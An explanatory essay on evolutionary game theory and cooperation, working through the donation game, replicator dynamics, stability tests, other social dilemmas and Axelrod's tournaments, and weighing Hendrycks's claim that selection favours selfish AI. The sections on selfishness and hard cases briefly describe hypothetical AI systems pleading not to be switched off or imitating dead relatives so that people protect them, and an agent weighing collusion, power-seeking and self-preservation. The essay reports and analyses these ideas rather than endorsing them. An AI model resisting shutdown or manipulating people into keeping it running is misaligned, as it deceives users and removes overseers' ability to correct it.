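# The evolution of cooperation and selfishness, and what it implies for the risks of artificial agents

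## What selfishness and cooperation mean when nobody intends anything

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the successful ones leave more copies. Biologists have used it for about fifty years to explain how animals treat one another. The mathematics does not require genes or even living things, and scholars have also applied it to customs, firms, ideas and, more recently, AI systems. Developers extend the AI systems that do well, rivals imitate them and customers run more copies of them, while less successful systems fall out of use. If this process makes some systems more common, which behaviours will spread with them?

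Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will favour selfish behaviour in AI systems. He used "selfish" in a technical sense from biology, which does not imply that the systems would be greedy or want anything at all. This sense is easiest to see in a small game.

### The donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, and yet both end up worse off than if both had helped. Its simplest version is the donation game. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are:

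| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting yields 1 more in both cases, because a defector keeps the 1 that a cooperator gives up, and its choice doesn't affect what the partner gives. But two cooperators get 4 in total, and two defectors get nothing.

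*Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) gives the general conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for defecting on a cooperator (T) must exceed the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), which must exceed the payoff for mutual defection (P), which must exceed the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S). Here the payoffs are 3 > 2 > 0 > −1. A further condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. It holds here because 4 > 2.

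In the donation game, being selfish gains a player 1 whatever the partner does, but the gain isn't constant in every prisoner's dilemma. In the one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, two altruists get 11 each, two selfish players get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish player gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. Being selfish instead of altruistic therefore gains a player 9 against an altruist and 5 against a selfish player.

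As the cost c approaches the benefit b, mutual cooperation becomes worth less, but the temptation to defect does not shrink. According to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), no strategy can make cooperating the best reply when c = b, however much of the past it takes into account.

In evolutionary game theory, unlike ordinary game theory, the players need not think about these numbers. Each member of a population carries a strategy, a rule for what to do, such as "always defect". The member's payoffs add to or subtract from its fitness, the rate at which a variant leaves copies relative to the others. For animals, biologists usually measure this by expected offspring. A payoff of 3 therefore adds 3 to fitness, whether or not anyone enjoys it. Defectors spread when partners meet at random because they always save 1.

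Hendrycks uses "fitness" for the degree to which an AI system propagates. A system can propagate when customers adopt it, when its maker bases the next version on it, or when competitors imitate it, as TikTok's rivals did when they began pushing short clips on their own users. High fitness in this sense means that a design has spread widely, whether or not anybody is better off.

Many of the AI systems that researchers study in such games are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that can also act, for example by making moves in a game, sending messages or running code. Its developer or user usually steers it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before any other input.

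An artificial agent's instructions can act as its strategy. Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents goals such as "fix bugs in this operating system" together with limits such as "don't lie", and a company that edits the limit has made a new variant. The donation game also applies to these agents with little change. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, uses a version with three players who each start with 2 points. In one setting, a cooperator gives up 0.6 points and each of the other two players receives 0.6. If all three cooperate, each finishes with 2.6 points, compared with 2 if all defect. A lone defector finishes with 3.2 and the two cooperators with 2 each. Each recipient gains only as much as the cooperator gives up, but the group gains overall because there are two recipients.

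### Selfish in effect

Hendrycks defines selfishness as egoistic or nepotistic behaviour that increases propagation, "often at the expense of others", and altruism as behaviour that increases the propagation of others. Neither definition refers to motive, so an animal can be selfish without understanding what its behaviour achieves. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A gene that made males spare all cubs would become rarer, since its carriers would father fewer of their own.

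Biologists separated behaviour from motive long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and neither determines the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that parents who really care about their children may raise more of them than parents who only pretend to, so selection could favour sincere affection. A person can also act out of pure kindness without affecting how many descendants anyone has. So even if selection favours behaviour that is selfish in effect, the animal or AI system need not have selfish aims.

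An AI system might also have selfish aims. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reserve the ordinary sense of "selfish" for systems that understand what they are and how they came about, and that aim to keep existing regardless of what their designers want. A chess program does not qualify, because we can only describe it as if it wanted to win.

The biological vocabulary has more than two words. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton classified social behaviour by its effect on the individual that acts and on the individual at the receiving end. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, give the full scheme:

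| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses here are changes in the number of offspring over a whole lifetime. Under this scheme, selfish behaviour always causes a loss to someone else. In the looser wording of Hendrycks's paper, it "often" harms others, so a creature that finds food nobody else wanted could count as selfish. Hendrycks's later lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), leave out the "often". The stricter wording is better, because a definition that doesn't require harm to others barely distinguishes selfishness from success.

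### Cooperation, power and survival

In the donation game, "cooperate" names a single move in which a player gives up some payoff to benefit another. The move is altruistic only if the player never recovers that loss, and selfish people often cooperate for what they get in return. Hendrycks therefore distinguishes cooperation from altruism and lists several ways cooperation can arise. The setting may leave no room to compete. Cooperating may serve the individual's own interest, because both sides profit or because a defector would face punishment or feel guilty. Or the individual may simply have a cooperative or altruistic disposition.

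West and colleagues add that a behaviour counts as cooperation only if selection favours it at least partly because it benefits the recipient. An elephant that drops dung benefits itself and also feeds dung beetles, but it is not cooperating, because feeding the beetles is not why selection favours the behaviour. In their other example, two bacterial species live on each other's waste. They benefit each other, but this becomes cooperation only if one species evolves to produce extra waste because the other then thrives and returns more of its own.

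It also matters whether a loss means having fewer offspring than one otherwise would, or only fewer than somebody else. Suppose that helping adds 10 to the helper's own fitness and 20 to the partner's. In a pair with one helper and one non-helper, the helper gets 10 and the other gets 20, so the helper does worse than its partner. But a helper scores 10 more than a non-helper would with the same partner, so helpers spread even when pairs form at random. The biologist D. S. Wilson called this weak altruism. Many others, including West and colleagues, don't call it altruism at all, and the arithmetic supports them, because behaviour that raises its bearer's own fitness needs no special explanation.

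Selfishness also differs from collusion, power-seeking and self-preservation, which people tend to confuse with it. In a technical appendix, Hendrycks follows one selfish agent through a series of choices. It could collude with its competitors, but if they carry very different information from its own, competing may spread its information better. It could hoard power, but an agent that works alone may not survive, so it may do better to give some of its resources to offspring that can help it. Perfect copies would share any weakness that a rival discovered, so it has reason to make its offspring slightly different from itself. Finally, in an emergency, the selfish choice may be to die to save them. Collusion, power-seeking or self-preservation may help an agent spread in particular circumstances, but showing that requires evidence about those circumstances.

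### Hard cases

If people copy a program because they like it, its appeal raises its fitness, but it is selfish only if it harms them. A spelling checker that saves its users time is a case of mutual benefit. Hendrycks's examples are more worrying. They are systems that imitate a dead relative or plead not to be switched off, so that people grow attached to them and protect them whether or not the systems feel anything.

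Boudry and Friederich think this way of talking can mislead. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels cunningly manipulate dog breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. That would not be strictly wrong, but it would add nothing to the explanation that people breed the dogs because they find them cute. In their view, talk of selfish replicators explains something mainly where no one with intentions is doing the choosing. This is a reason not to picture a popular program as a schemer, but it is a weaker objection to the definition, which depends only on effects. A program that stays in use by making its owner miserable has that effect even though the owner keeps choosing it.

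A system that replaces a worker is harder to classify. Hendrycks calls this "often selfish behavior without any intent" and adds that the system may not even know what a human is. One difficulty is deciding who acted. An employer chose to buy the system and dismiss the worker, and Hendrycks concedes that AIs are not the direct and only cause in many such examples. Another is deciding what to count. Hendrycks's appendix measures selfishness by the spread of information, not by wellbeing, but the worker has lost a wage, which is a matter of wellbeing. The example fits the definition only if one counts the roles that AI systems and people fill, so that each job taken over is a gain for AI systems and a loss for people. Hendrycks does treat automation as an indicator that selection favours AIs over humans, but this is quite different from counting offspring, and the case is doubtful under Hamilton's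 scheme.

Whether vampire bats are altruistic when they share food depends on the period considered. A bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats quite often fail to feed. Others in the group then regurgitate blood for the hungry one. Hendrycks lists this as altruism, which it is on the night itself, but the donor may be repaid later. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson and colleagues found that bats were more likely to feed those that had recently fed them. The review *Reciprocity* describes later experiments that tested this pattern in captivity. Researchers removed single bats from their colony, fasted them for a day and returned them to see which bats would feed them. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) reports that females often feed unrelated bats with which they have a social bond.

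If the help is returned, the donor gains over its lifetime, and sharing blood counts as mutual benefit rather than altruism. It is less certain that the help is reliably returned. *Game theory in biology* describes a long debate over whether animals reciprocate in the strict sense, and cites a review that found that firm evidence is rare. Lifetime fitness is also very hard to measure. An observer who sees a single donation cannot tell whether it was altruism or mutual benefit, and the same would be true of someone who saw an AI system give something up on one occasion.

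The worker bee seems at first to be the clearest altruist. Her sting has barbs that stick in the skin of mammals, so she cannot pull it out, and she dies. *Queens stay, workers leave* notes that a queen's sting is smoother and that she could in principle use it again. Losing the sting makes the worker's defence more effective. *Appetite for self-destruction* reports that the detached sting can go on pulsating, delivers more venom and releases a chemical alarm signal. According to *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, the bee may also go on harassing the intruder after losing her sting. Any scheme would class her behaviour as altruism, because she dies and the hive benefits.

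The bee's death still benefits her genes. Workers typically have no offspring and pass on their genes by helping the queen, a close relative, produce more offspring. For Hendrycks, the bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because her death helps copies of that information survive in her relatives. He often takes this second view when writing about AI, so he applies the word "selfish" to systems that are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans.

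Any trait that evolves by natural selection must have increased the number of copies of the genes behind it, so those genes can always be described as selfish. Sober and Wilson concluded that, on this usage, "altruistic" would apply only to behaviour that cannot evolve. The claim that evolution favours selfishness would then be true by definition, and would not help us predict how a bee treats the hive or how an AI system treats its users. To predict that, we first have to specify whose copies are being counted and who loses by the behaviour. An AI system that gave up some of its own resources to near-copies of itself, and took resources from people, would be altruistic towards the copies and selfish towards the people. The dispute over AI concerns how such systems would treat people.

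## How defectors spread through a population of cooperators

A defector in the donation game saves the cost c every time it plays. The effect on the population depends on how payoffs influence which strategies are copied. The usual model is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average.

The replicator equation applies to imitation as well as to breeding, as Traulsen and Hauert explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a rule for imitators. Each player compares its latest payoff with that of another player picked at random and, if the other earned more, adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A large population that follows this rule obeys the equation.

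### Deriving the equation for the donation game

Take a very large population in which partners meet at random, and let x be the share of cooperators. Every player meets a cooperator with probability x and then receives b. Defectors therefore earn bx on average, and cooperators, who also pay the cost, earn bx − c. Weighting each payoff by the share of players who earn it gives the population's average:

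x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx = (b − c)x

Cooperators earn less than this average, and the shortfall is:

(bx − c) − (b − c)x = −c(1 − x)

The replicator equation multiplies this difference by the cooperators' current share:

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

The rate at which the cooperators' share changes, dx/dt, is negative whenever the population contains both types, so their share keeps falling. The benefit b does not affect this rate because cooperators and defectors receive it equally often. If help became a hundred times more valuable, defectors would spread as fast as before, but the population would lose a hundred times as much benefit.

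The equation has an exact solution. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at the constant rate c. With c = 1 and a starting ratio of 99 to 1, the two types are equally common when e^t = 99, which is at t = 4.6. The ratio reaches 1 to 99 at t = 9.2. A unit of time here is however long a strategy takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 while it earns 1 more than the average. With b = 3, the payoffs change as follows:

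| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.97 | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| 2.3 | 91% | 1.73 | 2.73 | 1.82 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 6.9 | 9% | −0.73 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 9.2 | 1% | −0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in every row, so selection keeps favoring defection, even as the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02. A defector at the end earns 0.03, far less than a cooperator earned at the start. This happens because copying depends on how a strategy's payoff compares with its rivals' at the time, not on how the strategy's spread affects everyone's payoffs. Early defectors do well because they have cooperators to exploit, and each cooperator who imitates them leaves one fewer to exploit.

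### Which strategies can resist invasion

The replicator equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent, so a population of only cooperators would stay that way until the first defector appeared, by mutation or because somebody tried something new. It is therefore useful to know whether a rare new strategy can spread when another is common.

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The paper introduced a test for whether a mutant strategy, such as defection, can spread through a population. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when most of the population adopts it, no mutant strategy has higher reproductive fitness.

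In the formal definition, E(I, J) is the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). The first condition is enough because a rare newcomer almost always meets residents, so it fails if it does worse against them than they do against one another. The second condition is needed because a newcomer that does equally well against residents can become more common by luck until newcomers start to meet each other.

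Defection is stable in the donation game, even though a population of defectors earns nothing. Against a defector, another defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −1. Even a player who cooperated only one time in ten would earn −0.1. Cooperation is not stable, because a defector earns 3 against a cooperator, while another cooperator earns only 2.

A stable strategy needn't be aggressive. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five strategies. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics, and "Mouse" fled as soon as its opponent used them. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points because of its injuries, and a Mouse averaged 19.5. "Retaliator" fought harmlessly unless attacked. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against one another, and a Hawk among them averaged −18.1.

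Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was evolutionarily stable, although a Mouse among Retaliators earned 29.0, the same as a Retaliator. The tie is a problem under their own formal definition, because Retaliators earn no more against Mice than Mice earn against each other. Mice could therefore become more common by chance. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that if Mice made up more than 7% of the population, a strategy that occasionally attacked to test its opponents would replace Retaliator as the most common type.

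Their conclusion also depended on the payoffs. If retreating reduced an animal's fitness as much as a serious injury, as it might for an animal that fights only once in its life, Hawk would do best.

### Chance in small populations

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. The Moran process models selection in a small population. At each step, one of the N members copies itself, and fitter members are more likely to do so. The copy replaces a member picked at random, so the population stays the same size. Researchers have also run this process on strategies that language models wrote.

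Sooner or later, one type takes over the whole population. A neutral mutant, which has the same fitness as everybody else, does so with probability 1/N, because each of the N members alive today has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the entire later population. Selection favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over is greater than 1/N, and opposes it if the chance is smaller.

Traulsen and Hauert derive a formula that fits the donation game. Suppose that each extra point of payoff raises a member's odds of being copied by about 10%, and that b = 3 and c = 1 as before. The chances of taking over are then:

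| Population | One cooperator among defectors | Neutral mutant | One defector among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | about 4 in a million | 1% | 10% |

A lone cooperator has a reasonable chance of taking over a population of 10, even though selection favors defectors, but almost no chance in a population of 100. Most lone defectors also die out, because a single member can easily be replaced before it has made a copy of itself. But if defectors keep appearing, one of the first few dozen will probably take over.

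In a small population, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators also depends on b. No one plays against itself, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator does. This widens the gap from c to c + b/(N − 1). With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 1.33 in a population of 10 and 4 in a population of 2. The effect is larger in smaller populations because helping one individual means helping a larger share of one's competitors.

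The same effect can make weak altruism, which spreads in a large population, lose out in a small one. With the earlier gains of 10 for the helper and 20 for its partner, a non-helper in a population of two earns 20 and the helper earns 10, so the non-helper is more likely to take over. With three members the two types tie, and with four or more the helpers are ahead. A few rival firms form a population of about this size, so a firm may refuse a profitable deal because a rival would profit more from it.

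In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed a new test of evolutionary stability. A strategy is stable in a population of size N only if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and less than a 1/N chance of replacing them. They found that in small populations a strategy can pass the older test and fail this one, or the other way round.

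### Games in which cooperation survives

Defection takes over the donation game because it yields a higher payoff than cooperation against both cooperators and defectors. In other social dilemmas, defection has only one of these advantages. Most theoretical and laboratory work on human cooperation has assumed that all social dilemmas have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and *Why humans might help strangers* criticises this assumption.

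*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) gives the payoff orderings for four games. T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Where a large, randomly mixing population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Everyone defects |
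| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Everyone cooperates |

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* explains the snowdrift game with a story about two people in a car on a road blocked by a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the snow alone reduces a person's payoff by c. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one does, the shoveller gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, it is better to stay in the car if the other person shovels (3 instead of 2.5), but better to shovel if the other person stays in the car (2 instead of 0).

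Each strategy therefore does well when it is rare. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) gives the stable share of cooperators as (S − P)/(S − P + T − R), which is 2/2.5, or 80%. At that point both types earn 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 each would earn if everyone shovelled. When clearing the snow costs 2, only half the population shovels, and the average payoff is 1.5, compared with 2 if everyone shovelled. In a finite population, one type must eventually die out by chance, but the expected time until that happens grows exponentially with population size.

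Yeast cells can face a similar situation. Some make an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars, which yeast prefers. Making the enzyme uses up a cell's resources, and only about 1% of the simple sugars stay with the cell that did the work. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an experiment in which Gore and colleagues created strains that did not make the enzyme and grew them alongside strains that did. In most cases the two settled into a stable mixture. The cells that did not make the enzyme did not take over, even though they could use nearly all of the sugar the others produced.

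According to *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, the yeast's snowdrift game can become a prisoner's dilemma, or a game in which producers always outcompete the cheats, depending on how much fitness a producer loses by making the enzyme and how much of the sugar it keeps. In *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) used experiments and mathematics to show that a yeast population can do better with some cheats than with none. This is impossible in the donation game, where every additional cooperator raises the average payoff.

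In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and either can abandon the other to catch a hare. Suppose each gets 3 from a shared stag, and someone who waits for the stag alone gets 0. A hare hunter gets 2 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If a share x of the population hunts stag, stag hunters get 3x on average and hare hunters get 1 + x. The two are equal when x is 50%. Stag hunters take over if they start above that share and disappear if they start below it.

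In a stag hunt, cooperation and defection are both evolutionarily stable strategies. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, pointed out that when a game has more than one such strategy, the population's initial composition determines which one it reaches. A few defectors cannot take over a population that hunts stag, but a population that hunts hare may never change, even though everyone would gain if all switched.

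Chance can help a small population out of this trap. Nowak and colleagues found that, when payoffs have only a slight effect on copying, selection favours a single newcomer if the threshold is below one third and the population is large enough. This is because, on average, about a third of a newcomer's encounters are with its own kind while its strategy is spreading. If a shared stag were worth 5 to each hunter, the threshold would be 25%, and a lone stag hunter would have a better than neutral chance of taking over any population of more than eight. If the stag were worth 3, the threshold would be 50%, and the lone stag hunter would not have this advantage.

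### Many players and a shared resource

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each of M players either pays c into a common pool or pays nothing. The pool grows by a factor of r, and all the players share it equally, including those who paid nothing. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes. But each contribution returns only 3/5 = 0.6 to the player who made it, a net loss of 0.4, so a lone defector earns 2.4 while the other four earn 1.4.

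Cooperators in such groups always earn c(1 − r/M) less than defectors. Their share therefore follows the same replicator equation as in the donation game, with 0.4 in place of c, and defectors take 2.5 times as long to spread. With a hundred players the gap is 0.97, so defectors spread almost as fast as in the donation game. With only two players, contributors get back 1.5 from each contribution they make, so cooperators take over.

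The result changes again if players can stay out of the game. Traulsen and Hauert consider "loners", who take a small fixed payoff, better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Defectors do better than cooperators, loners do better than defectors, and once most players have dropped out, a few cooperators in a small group do better than loners, which starts the cycle again. When selection is strong and new strategies appear rarely, the population spends half its time with everybody staying out, a quarter with everybody cooperating and a quarter with everybody defecting. If nobody can stay out, it spends essentially all its time defecting.

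The "tragedy of the commons", a phrase that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, is the same problem with a resource that people can use up. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 3 units of damage to the grass, so each herder loses 0.3. The owner gains 0.7 and the group as a whole loses 2. If all ten add an animal, each of them ends up 2 worse off. Restraint is the cooperative choice, because a herder who holds back gives up 0.7 and saves the other nine a total of 2.7.

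A real pasture can also collapse. The replicator equation cannot show this because it tracks the share of each strategy and ignores the size of the population, so a group of defectors that is doing badly looks the same as one that is dying out. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, a study of microbes, notes that a population may crash if cheats spread and the shared product is essential for growth.

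### What the model assumes

The defectors' takeover in the donation game depends on random pairing, which makes a cooperator no more likely than a defector to meet another cooperator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Nowak and May in which players occupy the squares of a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours. When T is 2.8, R is 1.1, P is 0.1 and S is 0, defectors fill the grid within six generations. If T is lowered to 1.2, the two types coexist indefinitely, although defecting still earns a higher payoff against any one neighbour. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) reviews many such departures from the replicator equation, some due to spatial structure and others to random fluctuations.

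The model also assumes that partners meet only once and remember nothing. If they met again, a cooperator could refuse to help a player who had refused before. Players in the model cannot fine a defector, exclude it from the group or warn others about it. Where players can do these things, a defector may lose more than the c it saves by not helping, and cooperators then spread under the replicator equation.

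## Reciprocity in repeated games, and why it breaks down

In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to play a prisoner's dilemma for several rounds. Theory predicted that the players would defect, but they seemed to become more cooperative over time. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) recounts the reply of the mathematician John Nash, who argued that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than a single-round one. Players who will meet again can reward help by helping in later rounds and punish a refusal by refusing in turn. Biologists call this direct reciprocity.

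The usual model adds one number to the game, the continuation probability w. After each round, the same two players play again with probability w and otherwise never meet again. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or 10 rounds if w = 0.9.

It matters that nobody knows which round is last. If both players knew it was the tenth, both would defect in it, because neither could suffer for it later. Nothing they did in the ninth round could then change the tenth, so they would defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument fails if another round is always possible, because it has no last round to start from.

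### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each program got 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random.

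The winner, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, was also the shortest program. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit-for-tat also won. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, because each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last.

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament without outscoring its opponent in any match. Over 200 rounds against tit-for-tat, a program that always defects earns 204 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, while tit-for-tat earns 199. But two copies of tit-for-tat earn 600 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score over all matches, so tit-for-tat's narrow losses to defectors mattered little compared with its gains from long cooperation. He credited its success to never defecting first, answering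 a defection at once, returning to cooperation when its opponent did, and being simple enough for others to understand.

Tit-for-tat's victories also depended on which other programs had entered. According to Hilbe and colleagues, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anybody had submitted it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the entries' original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. Many entrants knew how well tit-for-tat had done in the first tournament and had designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

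When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves come out wrong, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten and the average rate of cooperation fell to 65%. They point out that this test is a little unfair, since the entrants would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them. They also added 209 newer programs to the field. Programs trained by automated search took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Researchers have since held similar tournaments with language models as the players.

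### When reciprocity resists defection

A tournament has a fixed list of entrants, but in a 1981 paper Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton considered how tit-for-tat would fare in a population where successful strategies become more common. They concluded that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if partners are likely enough to meet again.

The donation game shows where this condition comes from. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so each earns b − c for 1/(1 − w) rounds. A player who always defects gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the expected payoffs over a whole relationship are:

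| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Player always defects | 3 | 0 |

Rare defectors in a population of tit-for-tat players do worse than the residents if:

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, which simplifies to:

w > c/b

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives w > c/b as the condition for direct reciprocity, where w is the probability of another round, b is the benefit to the player who receives help, and c is the cost to the player who gives it. A player who refuses to help saves c now but, if there is another round, loses the b that the partner would have given. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must be above 1/3, so relationships need to last slightly more than 1.5 rounds on average. The size of the benefit matters here, unlike in the one-shot game, because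 tit-for-tat players direct most of their help to one another.

With Axelrod's payoffs the condition is stricter. Constant defectors cannot invade if w is above 1/2, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against tit-for-tat. Each pair of rounds is worth 5 to this player, while two rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 3w, because the second round happens only with probability w. Cooperating is therefore better only if w is above 2/3.

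A population that always defects can also resist tit-for-tat. Let x be the share of tit-for-tat players and the rest be defectors. A tit-for-tat player earns x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c on average, and a defector earns xb. The two are equal when:

x = c(1 − w)/(w(b − c))

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1/1.8, or 5.6%. Tit-for-tat spreads if its share of the population is above this and dies out if it is below. The game has become a stag hunt in which cooperators need only a small share to spread. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that they could gain a foothold by clustering. If tit-for-tat players met one another in 1 of every 21 encounters, and defectors hardly ever met them, tit-for-tat would earn as much as defectors earn among themselves.

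Tit-for-tat can also gain a foothold by chance. Nowak and colleagues found that selection can favour a lone newcomer if the threshold is below one third, and here it is 5.6%. In a population of 100 where, as before, each extra point raises a member's odds of being copied by about 10%, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors takes over about 5% of the time. A neutral newcomer would do so 1% of the time, and a lone player who always cooperates would have practically no chance, because defectors would exploit it in every round.

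### Mistakes, and strategies that recover from them

Tit-for-tat is fragile when players sometimes do the wrong thing. Suppose that two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A defects by accident in the second round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

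B copies the defection in round 3, A copies B's defection in round 4, and they keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That may restore cooperation, or it may leave both of them defecting. Over a long enough game, each of the four possible outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds, however rare mistakes are. Their average payoff is (2 + 3 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1, which is half of what they would get by cooperating throughout and the same as they would get by choosing every move with a coin toss.

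In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a more lenient rule, generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes answers defection with cooperation too. If it forgives too often, its partner does better by defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, in a long relationship, a player who defects once against a cooperating partner gains 2 (5 instead of 3), then loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3) if the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q). Defecting gains nothing as long as this loss is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A constant defector would earn 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which beats mutual cooperation only if q is above 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit. At that rate, a single mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

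Generous players can't invade a population of defectors by themselves. In the simulations that Hilbe and colleagues describe, populations often moved from constant defection to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players, who retaliated strictly, reduced the number of defectors. More forgiving players, who lost less to mistakes, then replaced the tit-for-tat players. In an interview with Discover magazine, Sigmund warned against concluding that generous cooperation is the usual outcome.

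In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund proposed another rule, win-stay lose-shift. The player repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches. Suppose again that A defects by accident. A earns 3, so it defects again. B earns −1, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Hilbe and colleagues note that, among rules that depend only on the previous round, this is the only one that cooperates with copies of itself, retaliates against defection and corrects errors.

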